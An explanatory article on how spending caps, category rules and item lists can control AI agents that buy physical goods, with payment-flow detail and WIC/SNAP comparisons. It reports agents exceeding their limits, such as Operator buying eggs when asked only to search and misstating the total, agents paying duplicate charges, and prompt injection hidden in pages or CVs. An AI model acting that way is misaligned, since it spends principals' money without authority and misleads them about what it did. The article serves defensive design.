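# Spending limits and purchase controls for AI agents that buy physical goods

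## How does an AI agent buy something, and where can the purchase be stopped?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. By early 2025 some agents could search for a product, fill a cart and pay. An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose money it spends. Its spending authority is what the principal has allowed it to buy, from whom, for how much and until when. Spending controls hold the agent to that authority. A budget cap sets a maximum amount for one purchase or for a period. A category restriction allows or blocks kinds of shop or item. An approval threshold requires a person to agree before the agent pays if the purchase exceeds a set amount or meets a set condition.

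Agents differ in how much they decide alone. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce by agents, distinguishes four levels. An advisory agent only recommends. A supervised agent carries out pre-approved kinds of transactions, and people approve the exceptions. A delegated agent handles a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review its work from time to time. A fully autonomous agent has only high-level goals and constraints.

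An office delegates in this sense when it lets an agent reorder supplies to keep the cupboard full. Suppose the agent has a payment card and logins at several shops, and the office manager limits it to $50 per purchase and $400 per month. The agent can then make eight $50 purchases a month, or forty at $10.

### From request to delivery

A colleague writes to the agent that the office is nearly out of printer paper and pens. The agent has to work out what to search for (which size of paper, how many reams, how soon), compare offers, choose a shop and fill a cart. At checkout it confirms the items, delivery address and shipping method, and submits the card details. It can abandon the order at no cost until it submits those details.

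Visa's *Fiscal 2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes the firms that the payment then passes through. The shop sends the transaction data to an acquirer, usually a bank or processing firm that handles card payments for shops. The acquirer passes the data to the card network, here Visa, which passes them to the issuer, the bank or firm that provides the office's card. The issuer checks the balance or credit line and answers yes or no, and this answer is called the authorisation. Visa does not issue cards or extend credit. The trade publication Payments Dive also describes a payment processor, which connects the shop with the acquirer and the customer's bank.

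Authorisation places a hold on the card without moving any money, and the shop collects, or "captures", the amount later. The hold for an online card payment usually lasts seven days, according to *Place a hold on a payment method*, a guide from Stripe, a large payment processor. The hold lapses if the shop has not captured the money by then. If the shop captures only part, the rest becomes available to the customer again. After capture, the banks exchange the transaction information (clearing) and the money (settlement), to use the terms in Herbst-Murphy's *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (2013).

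The final charge can exceed the authorised amount, which complicates setting a cap. Visa's *Processing Split-Shipment Card-Absent Transactions* (2020), guidance for online shops, allows a difference of up to 15% to cover shipping and tax. In one of its examples, a $100 order ships in two parcels, charged at $70 and $40. The $110 total is within the tolerance, so the shop needs no second authorisation. In another, a $100 order comes to $120, so the shop should charge $100 and request a new authorisation for the remaining $20.

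In the office example, suppose the shop authorises $46 for the paper and pens, and shipping and tax bring the order to $52. The issuer compares $46 with the $50 cap and approves it, so the final charge can exceed the cap without anyone breaking a rule. If the total came to $54 instead, the shop would charge $46 and ask for another $8, and both requests would pass. An office that wants the $50 cap to include shipping and tax has to compare the cap with the delivered total at checkout, before the card message goes out.

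The shop then ships the goods, someone at the office opens the parcel, and the office returns anything wrong for a refund. If the office cancels before shipment, the shop should reverse the authorisation within 72 hours under Visa's guidance.

### Where the purchase can be stopped

Six points along this route give somebody, or some piece of software, the chance to stop the order.

| Point of control | Information available there | Way of stopping the order |
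|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | The request, and every page the agent has read | Decline, or ask first |
| The software around the model | The proposed order, past orders, the principal's rules | Withhold the payment step |
| The wallet or card | Amount, shop, date | A limit on that card, or cancellation |
| The issuer and card network | The card message, and patterns across many accounts | Decline the charge |
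| The shop | The cart, the address, the customer's account | Refuse, or ask the buyer to confirm |
| Receipt of the goods | The goods themselves | Refuse the parcel or send it back |

The firms that handle the money know the least about the original request. The issuer sees the amount, the shop and the shop's line of business, but cannot tell whether anyone asked for the item. The shop sees the cart, but it doesn't know what the request said unless the agent passes that on in a form the shop can check, such as a signed mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase in which the issuer, the shop or the provider of the payment credentials may challenge the payment and send it back to the user. The shop may also require the user to return and confirm if it doubts it can meet the request.

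When an agent uses its owner's card at an ordinary shop, the purchase probably looks much like one the owner would make, so a card network's fraud screen is unlikely to flag it. Networks do stop a lot of fraud, and Visa reports blocking over 400,000 more fraudulent online transactions a day in 2025 than in the year before.

In an early accident, an order passed most of these points. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator found some at $5.99 from a shop with a $20 minimum order, then bought a dozen for $31.43 through the grocery service Instacart, although Fowler had asked only for a search. OpenAI had designed Operator to request confirmation before any purchase, and said that its failure to do so was a mistake. Fowler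 had logged the agent in to an account with a saved card, so neither the shop nor the card issuer had an obvious reason to object. He learned of the purchase from an alert from the card's app. A $50 cap would not have stopped the order, and the agent's own bookkeeping would not have helped either, because Operator reported the total as $19.68.

### Instructions and enforced rules

Judging by OpenAI's statement, Operator's confirmation step depended on the model recognising when to ask. Any limit that exists only in the agent's instructions has the same weakness. The model processes "Never spend more than $50" as text, together with the colleague's message and the shop's pages, and usually follows it. A rule in ordinary code outside the model compares the order total with $50 and releases the payment only if the total is within the limit. Engineers call such a check deterministic because the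 same order always gets the same answer, regardless of the wording on a shop's page.

The difference matters most when someone is trying to interfere. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written to change what the agent does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that any web page, embedded document, advertisement or script could contain it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that the problem is hard to fix because a language model has no separate channels for data and instructions. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. A job applicant can therefore hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may act on it. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by separating commands from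 data, but David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, and recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do.

David C cites the principle that a model reading text from an outsider should have only the outsider's privileges. This is hard to apply to a shopping agent, which has to read sellers' pages to buy from them. The practical answer is to let the model read pages and propose purchases, and have other software release the money.

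Newer models resist these attacks far better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 are more mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, while those arriving through tools and outside content, such as a shop's page, worked more often. A principal with a good model can reasonably worry less about injection than in 2025, but an attacker can easily try many times, and an enforced limit holds whichever model the agent runs on.

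Even an enforced rule can fail if the code takes the price from the agent, because the agent may be wrong. A $25 cap that relied on Operator's figure of $19.68 would have allowed the $31.43 egg purchase. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a payment service that avoids this by taking the facts of a purchase only from the authenticated checkout. If a signed $200 checkout arrives with a separate statement that the price is $1, the service rejects it.

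Code also cannot enforce a condition it never receives. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the agent presents a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier for general use. The shop never receives the instruction not to buy, which stays with the company that runs the agent. Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that other systems can check (search for 15 minutes, no purchase), having the user approve them, and having the shop check the order against them at checkout. This works for limits such as "no purchase" or "$50", but less well for "nothing we already have plenty of", which a person or a system still has to judge.

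### Four kinds of failure

An agent can order the wrong size of paper or miss a delivery fee even when nobody is trying to deceive it. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 291 simulated shopping tasks at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Each task called for a basket of items that belonged together, the best permitted combination of coupons, and a final price, including delivery, that fitted the budget. The best performer, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, met every requirement in 61.2% of tasks and the budget in 86.3%. Without extended reasoning, it met the budget in only 61.9%. The failure rates overstate the risk to a shopper's money, because a clumsy explanation or a second-best coupon also counted as failure, and so could spending less than a stated range. The test did not include the GPT-6 models. Even so, where a program can do the budget arithmetic, including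 fees and discounts, it is better not to leave it to the model.

Manipulation requires an adversary, such as someone who hides text on a product page to send the office agent to a more expensive seller, or a seller who asks for money it is not owed. It can happen even if the agent's principal has done nothing wrong and has written excellent instructions.

Overspending through repetition or a fault is harder to spot because each purchase can look acceptable on its own. For example, if a shop's confirmation page fails to load, an agent may retry the order and end up buying three boxes of paper at $46 each. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, notes that rules that check one transaction at a time miss this, since a series of valid payments can still exceed the principal's intended limit. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small budgets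 to buy data from simulated sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment for something already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

One of their tasks had a budget of $0.024. Sonnet paid the duplicate charge and finished at $0.013. Opus refused, bought the same data from another seller for more, and finished at $0.022. Sonnet spent less and stayed well within the cap, so only a comparison with past receipts would have caught its mistake. The purchases were data costing fractions of a cent, and a dishonest seller made the repeat request, so the case partly involves manipulation. Three of the 12 models made no payment or budget errors.

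A spending cap limits the damage from a runaway agent. In *APEX* (2026), a test of automatic payments for access to online software, an enforced spending policy cut total spending by $150, or 27.3%, compared with no policy. Only 52.8% of requests succeeded under the policy, because it blocked those that went over budget.

The person using the agent can also misuse it. For example, a colleague might ask for $45 headphones "for the meeting room" and take them home. The agent has understood the request, nobody has tampered with it, and the purchase is within both limits. A model may refuse when the dishonesty is plain, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra behaves more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when users ask it to help commit fraud. But nothing in the headphone request looks dishonest, so the agent has no reason to refuse. A second person who checks receipts against what is in the meeting room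 is more likely to catch the misuse.

### What physical goods add

In the purchases that Chen and colleagues studied, the data arrived immediately and the payments were final. Physical goods such as paper and pens have to be shipped and can be returned, both of which complicate the controls.

Budget caps and category restrictions don't control where an order is delivered, so a manipulated agent could buy the right paper at the right price and send it to a stranger. A simple software check can prevent this by refusing any address other than the office's.

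If the pens are out of stock for ten days, the original hold lapses and the shop has to authorise the charge again. A spending record that adds up authorisations will then count the pens twice unless it subtracts the lapsed hold. An order placed on the 30th may post to the account the following month, and the office manager has to decide which month's $400 it counts against.

Delivery and other charges can exceed the price of the goods. Of the $31.43 that Operator spent, $13.19 was for the eggs and the rest went on delivery, service fees, a tip, a priority fee and a bag. A minimum order, by contrast, can lead an agent to buy more goods than the user asked for.

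A budget needs a rule for when to restore money after a partial return. If the office sends back $9 worth of pens from a $52 order, the agent could regain $9 of its monthly allowance when it requests the return, when the shop receives the parcel, or when the refund reaches the card. Restoring the $9 before the refund arrives lets the agent spend money that may never come back. *TrustBound* takes a related precaution when a task ends. If the task has claimed $300 of a $500 trip budget, the $300 stays reserved because it may already have been spent.

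Some goods are also dangerous, or legal only for certain buyers. A $14 bottle of strong solvent passes both of the office's limits and may come from the same shop as the paper. The issuer can't tell the two apart from the card message, so only the model, a rule that checks individual items, the shop, or the person who opens the box could catch the solvent.

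## What does a budget cap prevent?

Both of the office's limits allow the solvent purchase because a budget cap depends only on amounts. A cap can still limit the loss. If the agent spent a month buying junk that no shop would take back, the $400 cap would keep the loss to $400, or eight purchases of $50. This assumes that the issuer's count of past spending is up to date and that shops charge exactly the amount they requested. Neither is always true, so the real maximum loss is somewhat higher.

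### How an issuer applies a cap

Stripe also lets businesses issue cards of their own, and its developer guides explain how the limits on those cards work. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, when a charge arrives from the card network, Stripe first checks that the account holds enough money, that the card is active and that the spending limits allow the charge. A monthly limit needs a running total, and Stripe's total includes both final charges and authorised amounts that shops have yet to collect. If S is the total so far this month and a is the new charge, the office's card should approve the charge only when

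a ≤ $50 and S + a ≤ $400.

If the card already has $300 in charges, a $46 order for paper brings the total to $346 and goes through. If it has $360 in charges, the same order would bring the total to $406, so Stripe declines it.

A business can add its own check. Stripe forwards each charge that has passed the first round to the business's server, with the amount, the shop's details and any notes the business attached to the card. In Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, the notes on an example card give an order number and an allowed supplier, so the server can compare a $99 charge with what that order should cost. This is a much tighter limit than a monthly cap. If the server doesn't respond within two seconds, Stripe applies a setting the business chose in advance. An office that cares about its cap should choose "decline" and accept that some good orders will fail when its server is down.

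The default limits are generous. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* lists a limit of $500 per day for a new card if the business sets none, which allows $15,000 in a 30-day month. Stripe also caps each charge at $10,000 unless the business asks it to remove the cap. An office that wants a limit of $400 per month has to set that itself.

Two of Stripe's rules stop an agent from exceeding a cap by switching cards. Spending on a replaced card still counts against the new card's limit, and a limit on a cardholder covers all of that cardholder's cards. However, Stripe lets a business give an agent permission to create cards and cardholders. An agent with that permission could open a new card under a new cardholder, with a new $500 daily allowance, so an office should not give that permission to the agent that does the shopping.

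### Monthly resets

The office's agent could spend $400 on 31 March and another $400 on 1 April without breaking the monthly cap, so the office could lose $800 in two days. Stripe starts its periods at midnight UTC, which is 5 p.m. on 31 March in San Francisco, so an agent there could spend all $800 in one afternoon.

A rolling window prevents this. At each new charge, the issuer adds up spending over the previous 30 days instead of the current month. An agent that spends $400 on 31 March can then buy nothing until 30 April, when that spending drops out of the window. But in a 31-day month, the agent could still spend $400 on the 1st and $400 on the 31st, and the office's accounts would show $800 for the month. An office with a strict monthly budget therefore needs both a rolling limit and a calendar-month limit.

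If a card offers only calendar periods, adding a daily limit prevents most of the excess spending around a reset. With limits of $100 per day and $400 per month, the agent can spend at most $200 across the last day of one month and the first day of the next.

Stripe describes its limits for agents as applying over "a rolling period", while in its general guide to spending controls the periods are date-based and start at midnight. The general guide is more specific and is probably right, but an office that depends on the difference should test which kind of period its card uses.

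### What moves the running total

The total can rise and fall within a month without any new order. Suppose the office has spent $300 when the agent orders paper and then pens.

| Event | Running total | Room left under $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier purchases | $300 | $100 |
| Shop authorises $46 for paper | $346 | $54 |
| Shop ships the paper and charges $52 with delivery | $352 | $48 |
| Shop authorises $40 for pens | $392 | $8 |
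| Pens are out of stock and the hold lapses | $352 | $48 |
| Agent buys $45 of envelopes | $397 | $3 |
| Pens ship late and the shop charges $40 | $437 | None ($37 over) |
| Office returns $9 of pens for a refund | $437, or $428 if refunds count | None |

The table assumes that an expired hold leaves the running total when the money returns to the account. Stripe releases the money when a hold expires, but a shop can still collect the charge afterwards. In the meantime, the agent treats the released money as available budget and spends it.

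Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that spending limits apply only to authorisations, and that the final charge on an approved authorisation always succeeds. This includes the extra 15% that shops may add to most online orders. *Handle Overcaptures*, a guide from Airwallex, another card provider, confirms that the issuer has to honour the extra amount.

This raises the most the office could spend. If the agent places eight $50 orders on the same day and every shop adds 15% for shipping and tax, the total comes to $460. If each order settles before the next one, the overrun is only $2.50, because six orders at $57.50 come to $345, a seventh brings the total to $402.50, and the issuer declines the eighth. To keep total spending within $400, the office could set the card's limit at about $347.

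A business can dispute larger overruns. In Stripe's example, a shop authorises $75 and then charges $92, well above the 15% tolerance. The business can compare the two amounts automatically and dispute the extra $17, but it must submit the dispute within 110 days of the charge clearing.

Simultaneous orders are a more serious problem, because the overrun isn't limited to a fixed percentage. Suppose the running total is $350 and three copies of the agent each place a $50 order at the same moment. If the issuer checks each order against the $350 total, it approves all three and the total reaches $500. Stripe warns that its running totals are "best-effort" and can lag by up to 30 seconds. In that time, a faulty agent that placed a $50 order every two seconds could place 15 orders, for a total of $750.

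The office can avoid this by keeping its own count. Before the agent pays, the office's software reads the total, adds the new order and saves the result as one indivisible step, so a second order cannot use the old total. The balance behind the card also offers some protection. Stripe deducts each authorised amount from it on approval, so keeping only $400 there probably sets a firmer ceiling than the spending limit alone. This works less well if several cards share the balance.

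A budget cap limits the net loss if refunds are subtracted from the spending total, and limits how much the agent buys if they are not. Ignoring refunds is simpler and safer, but an office that returns a lot of goods will run out of allowance early. If the office restores allowance after a return, its software should rely on its own order records, because Stripe's attempt to link each refund to the original purchase is, in Stripe's words, "an inexact science" and may link it to the wrong purchase or to none.

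### Virtual cards for agents

A cap works best on a card that nobody else uses. If the agent shares the office manager's card, a $400 limit also restricts the manager, and the running total mixes the manager's purchases with the agent's. The office can avoid this by giving the agent a virtual card, which is a card number with no physical card. A virtual card can have its own limits, and the office can cancel it without affecting any other card.

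Several firms launched such cards for agents in 2026. Mercury, a financial technology firm that serves businesses, introduced its Agent Cards in August. They give an agent its own card so it doesn't have to use a person's (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, 2026). On 17 September, Mastercard followed with a virtual card for online purchases, developed with the blockchain firm Alchemy (PYMNTS, *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments*, 2026). The cardholder can limit how much the agent spends, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout, and can also let it buy without checking in each time (Sataua, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, 2026). The retailer limit usefully supplements a cap because it stops a deceived agent from paying a fraudulent shop at all.

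Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes a narrower approach in Link, its consumer wallet, where the agent gets a new card for each purchase. The agent submits a request that names the seller and the amount and explains the purchase in at least 100 characters. The customer has 30 minutes to approve it. Link then issues a single-use card number, which the agent enters in the shop's checkout form. Link also limits spending per transaction, per day and per thirty days.

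The approved amount can include delivery. In one of Stripe's examples, an agent asks for $131 to buy running shoes, $120 for the shoes and $11 for shipping. If a shop reveals shipping or tax only after the buyer enters a card number, the agent has to request the higher total and the customer has to approve again. This solves most of the delivery problem at checkout. A shop can presumably still add a little to the final charge, because Link's cards run on the same issuing system.

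A single-use card also prevents some repeat purchases. If a confirmation page fails to load and the agent submits the same card again, the second payment fails. The agent could ask for another card, but the customer would then see a second request for the same paper. With physical goods, shipping can push an order so far above the first authorisation that the shop needs a second one, which it may be unable to get from a card that has already been used. Returns are less of a worry, since Stripe notes that a cancelled card can still receive refunds in several situations.

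In Stripe's launch announcement, *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill said that a person had to approve every request, and that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act alone. Link now lets people either approve each purchase or approve a budget and leave the rest to the agent, according to its page *Give your agent a wallet you control*. Meta's personal agent, Muse, uses Link and requires the user's approval for every purchase. At shops that don't accept Link directly, Stripe supplies Muse with a single-use card that covers only the approved purchase.

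Merchants say Stripe's one-time card counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. If many customers start using such cards, merchants will have a reason to steer agents towards other payment methods.

### Do models keep to a budget without enforcement?

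Many agents have no special card, only an instruction not to exceed some amount. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models followed such an instruction when bargaining over a price. One model played the buyer and another the seller. The products were real electronic devices, vehicles and homes with real retail prices, and GPT-4o estimated their wholesale costs. Nothing outside the model enforced the buyer's budget. The buyer's instructions gave the amount and added, "Only accept the deal if it's within budget; otherwise, reject the offer."

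The researchers ran nine models against one another on 50 products at five budget levels. For a laptop with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $800, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $900, $800 and $640. At the lowest budget, the right outcome was usually no deal, because the seller had instructions not to sell below cost.

| Buyer model | Deals over budget |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% |
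| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

All the violations came from the three budget levels below the retail price, so the overall rates understate how often the agents overspent when the budget was tight. The agents seem to have had trouble walking away from a purchase. An office agent has the same problem when the only paper in stock costs $58, even though it has nobody to bargain with.

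These models are now old, and their best successors do much better. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, three models (Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) made no budget errors, and each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks. This is encouraging, but 80 tasks are too few to rule out a low budget-error rate. If each task were an independent trial, a true rate of up to about 3.7% would still be compatible with these results at 95% confidence. The tasks also involved data, without the delivery fees and partial shipments that complicate a physical order.

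Other results from 2026 are worse, though they measure more than budgets. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models on economic tasks with various constraints and found violations in 8.5% to 40.6% of cases. GLM-5 had the lowest rate, followed by GPT-5.4 at 10.7%. Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that also did worst in the bargaining experiment, had the highest. The test didn't include the three models that did best on the payment tasks, so the two sets of results don't conflict. They suggest that a principal who runs a small or older model to save money should put little trust in a written budget.

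The wording of the budget matters too. Li and colleagues found that every agent in their shopping test complied less often when the user asked for a basket costing "around" a certain amount than when the user gave a cap or a range. In 36% of those cases the basket cost too little. The agents apparently treated the target as a maximum, which avoids overspending but may leave the office short of paper.

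An office with an enforced cap should still tell the agent its budget, or the agent will keep filling carts that the card then declines. The office doesn't have to reveal the card's full limit. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets settled sooner and won smaller discounts. The highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points, partly because a buyer with $640 can only afford a $1,000 laptop at a steep discount. Even so, "up to $35 for paper" is probably a better instruction than "up to $50" when the office knows that paper costs about $35.

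### Unwanted purchases under the cap

A cap limits the size of a loss but doesn't establish whether anyone wanted the purchase. This is true whether the limit is set on the card, in the office's software or in a signed AP2 mandate. A $50 cap allows both the $31.43 eggs and the $45 headphones. It also allows three separate $46 orders for paper, which total $138. Employees with purchase cards have long split their orders in the same way. The same cap blocks a $58 box of paper that the office badly needs.

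A monthly cap also resets each month, so the total loss depends on how soon someone notices. An agent that wrongly orders one extra $46 box each month stays far below the $400 cap but wastes $552 in a year. If it wasted the full $400 each month, the yearly loss would be $4,800.

A lower cap limits how much the agent can spend on such purchases but also blocks more good ones. If the office normally spends $180 per month, a $400 cap leaves $220 for mistakes before the card declines anything. A $200 cap leaves only $20, but the agent cannot equip a new employee without asking. An alert lets the office keep the higher cap and still learn of unusual spending early. Stripe suggests notifying the cardholder when spending crosses a threshold such as 80% of the limit. For this office that would be $320, far above its normal spending, so a threshold of about $220 would be more useful.

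## Can a category rule stop the wrong item?

To stop purchases like the $14 bottle of solvent, the office might add a rule about what the agent may buy. The easiest rule to set up uses the merchant category code, a four-digit number sent with each card charge that identifies the shop's line of business. The office can block certain codes or allow only a few. Company purchase cards for employees use the same codes.

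### What the code describes

The shop's acquirer assigns the code. Under Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025), the code should normally describe the shop's main business, measured by annual sales. One of Visa's examples is a shop that sells books, stationery, newspapers and CDs. Books bring in most of the money, so the shop's code is 5942, for bookshops. If the office's agent buys pens there, the issuer sees a purchase from a bookshop.

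A supermarket can sell paper, gift cards and wine under one merchant category code. If the agent spent $45 on any of these at the same online supermarket, the issuer would see the same amount, shop name and code. The issuer learns even less from a purchase on a general marketplace. The marketplace may use code 5262, for marketplaces, and may give only its own name in the charge, so the issuer may not know who sold the goods.

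The codes also vary for reasons unrelated to the purchase. The payments firm Fiserv notes in *Merchants Category Codes* that each acquirer can categorise shops differently. A shop's code can change as its sales change, so a charge that once went through may later fail.

Category codes work better where Visa requires a separate code for a particular product. Online gambling must carry code 7995 even if it isn't the seller's main business, and money orders and cryptocurrency also have required codes. Among physical goods, Visa gives special treatment to remote sales by pharmacies and tobacco shops. A US business that sells tobacco online along with other products must put the tobacco under its own code. Outside the US, the tobacco rule covers only businesses that also sell across borders. Visa's list of high-risk codes has no entry for alcohol shops, gift cards or solvents.

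### Blocked categories and allowed shops

The office can block the categories it distrusts or name the shops it trusts. Either rule makes mistakes in both directions.

| Rule | Wrongly blocks | Wrongly lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Block bookshops and liquor shops | Pens from a bookshop | Wine or a gift card from a supermarket |
| Allow only the office-supply category | Paper from a supermarket when the usual shops have none | Solvent from an office-supply shop, or a fraudulent shop with the right code |
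| Allow only three named shops | Cheaper paper from a fourth shop | Anything the three shops sell |

A list of allowed shops is a better choice than a list of blocked categories for an office that buys the same few things each month. Blocking categories requires the office to anticipate every bad purchase, and a fraudulent seller can register under a harmless category code. With an allowed list, the office will miss some bargains and face occasional delays. Visa took this approach in June 2026, when it let ChatGPT pay with customers' cards only at approved retailers, according to Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* (2026).

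Marketplaces weaken the allowed list because allowing one means allowing every seller on it. One of Visa's examples is a marketplace for sheep farmers with several hundred sellers, some of them individuals. An office should leave marketplaces off its list unless its own software can check the seller at checkout.

None of these rules stops the solvent if a trusted shop sells it. That requires a check on each item.

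### Health cards

US health spending cards let people pay medical costs with untaxed money from accounts that many employers offer. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, requires evidence that each purchase qualifies. A pharmacy's category code is poor evidence because pharmacies also sell sweets. Some shops can accept the cards because at least 90% of their sales are medical, but according to SIGIS (2024), the industry body that sets standards for these cards, meeting this "90% rule" does not prove that a particular purchase qualifies.

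Supermarkets and drug stores therefore use an Inventory Information Approval System, which checks the basket at the till. SIGIS's *Eligible Products* and a guide from the payment processor Paya describe its main parts. Suppose a customer buys $11 of bandages and $7 of sweets.

1. The shop has already loaded SIGIS's list of eligible products into its till software, and has marked its own-brand equivalents itself.
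2. The cashier scans the basket, and the software compares each product code with the list. The bandages match and the sweets don't.
3. The customer presents the card, and the software recognises it as a health card.
4. The software charges $11 to the card and marks the charge as medical. The customer pays the other $7 some other way.
5. The shop keeps a record of the items in case the IRS audits it.

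Visa's *IIAS Requirements for FSAs and HRAs* says the rule "virtually eliminates accidental non-qualified purchases". That is plausible, but there is firmer evidence from a food programme that officials have tested with undercover shoppers.

### WIC and its approved products

WIC is the programme through which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) provides food to low-income pregnant women, new mothers and young children. A WIC card holds quantities of particular foods, plus a dollar allowance for fruit and vegetables. Each state agency publishes a list of approved products, and every product code on it belongs to one food category and subcategory. The till looks up each scanned code and checks that the card has enough of that food left. It then deducts the quantity, and the customer pays separately for everything else.

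USDA's *WIC EBT Operating Rules* (2025) require shops' systems to handle up to 50,000 approved products per state and to apply a new list within 48 hours. A product that a state removes from the list could therefore remain eligible at some tills for two days. If the newest file is corrupt, the shop must return to the last good one.

The USDA (2013) sent undercover shoppers to 1,904 shops to make about 5,600 purchases. In some, the shopper tried to buy an unapproved product in place of a similar approved one, such as a sugary fruit drink instead of pure juice. In states that still used paper vouchers, 20.2% of shops allowed the swap, compared with 7.3% in states with electronic cards. For the fruit and vegetable allowance, the rates were 45.7% with vouchers and 19.0% with cards. The two groups of states may have differed in other ways, so the cards may not explain the whole gap.

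A later test, USDA's *WIC Vendor Management Study* of electronic cards in 2015, had better results. Shoppers made about 1,076 purchases at 584 shops in nine states, and no cashier let through an unapproved food. If shoppers tried to buy an unapproved food in about half of those purchases, the true rate is at most 0.6% at 95% confidence. Wrong refusals were more common, with 14% of shops refusing an approved product at least once, most often fruit or vegetables.

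An office that regularly buys thirty products could copy this design by listing their product codes and having its software refuse everything else, including the solvent. The software would also refuse some items it should allow. A pack of 12 pens has a different code from a pack of 10, so the agent could not buy the new size until someone added its code. That delay matters little for pens but more for first-aid supplies.

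### The SNAP restrictions of 2026

SNAP, the much larger US food-benefit programme, traditionally paid for nearly any food except hot meals. In 2026, states began to exclude particular products under waivers from the USDA. By 20 April, ten states had banned buying soda with SNAP money, and eight of them had also banned energy drinks. These rules have been harder to apply than WIC's list of permitted products because they list what a customer may not buy.

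USDA's *Clarifications on Food Restriction Waivers and Retailer Compliance* (2025) explains how the USDA enforces bans on buying certain foods with SNAP cards. Shops must update their tills and train their staff. After a 90-day grace period, undercover investigators try to buy banned products. A shop that sells one gets a warning letter. If it fails another check at least 30 days later, the USDA withdraws the shop's permission to accept SNAP cards, subject to review. The shop can reapply once its owners sign a statement acknowledging the rules.

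Online orders need an extra rule because the customer and the goods may be in different states. An order from a walk-in shop follows the rules of the shop's state, but an order from a warehouse follows the rules of the state that issued the card. For example, a warehouse outside Texas has to refuse a Texas card for soda. Both rules would work if an agent placed the order, because neither depends on who fills the cart.

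Deciding which products the ban covers is the hard part. *SNAP Chaos* (Brown and Muradyants, 2026) describes a chocolate-covered granola bar that is eligible in Idaho, restricted in Oklahoma and explicitly allowed in Louisiana. Iowa tried to simplify the decision by banning the foods it already taxed, so that shops could reuse the tax setting in their tills. But tax can depend on how a shop serves the food, which product codes don't show. According to FRAC, an advocacy group that opposes the restrictions, a fruit cup with a spoon attached was ineligible in Iowa, while a slice of cake with a fork was eligible.

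In *Nieves Aragon et al v Brooke Rollins USDA Complaint* (2026), SNAP recipients who challenged the waivers argued that states provide no comprehensive lists and so leave cashiers to interpret the rules. Brown and Muradyants cite industry estimates of more than $1.6 billion in costs to retailers. *States' SNAP Food Choice Restrictions*, an analysis for FRAC by Plata-Nino and Hartline-Grafton (2026), reports that Nevada expects to spend $3 million over 27 months and Wyoming at least $600,000 a year.

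The rules have also kept changing. In June 2026, a federal court struck down five states' waivers, including Iowa's. It held that Congress had defined "food" and had not authorised the USDA to waive the definition (Covington, *Federal District Court Vacates USDA SNAP Food Restriction Waivers*, 2026). Iowa then told shops to change their tills back (Iowa HHS, *Healthy SNAP Food Waiver Update*, 2026). The USDA appealed in August, and four more states started restrictions on 1 November. That month, SNAP recipients sued to block the 18 remaining waivers (Moran, *USDA faces lawsuit over remaining state SNAP waivers*, 2026).

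Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas (2026), in *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases*, compared households in the first ten states with restrictions to households elsewhere and found that the restrictions reduced soda purchases by SNAP households by about 13%. That figure includes soda that households bought with their own money, which the restrictions still allowed, so it doesn't show how often tills wrongly accepted SNAP benefits for soda. An agent can get around an item rule in a similar way if the shop account has a second saved card without the rule, so the office should remove other payment methods from the account.

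### Delivery addresses and quantities

An item list, like a budget cap, doesn't control where an order goes. The card issuer can't control this either. If the shop requests an address check, the issuer compares the billing address with the one on file for the cardholder, but the delivery address can be different. Either the office's own software has to check the delivery address in the final order, or the shop has to lock the account to one address.

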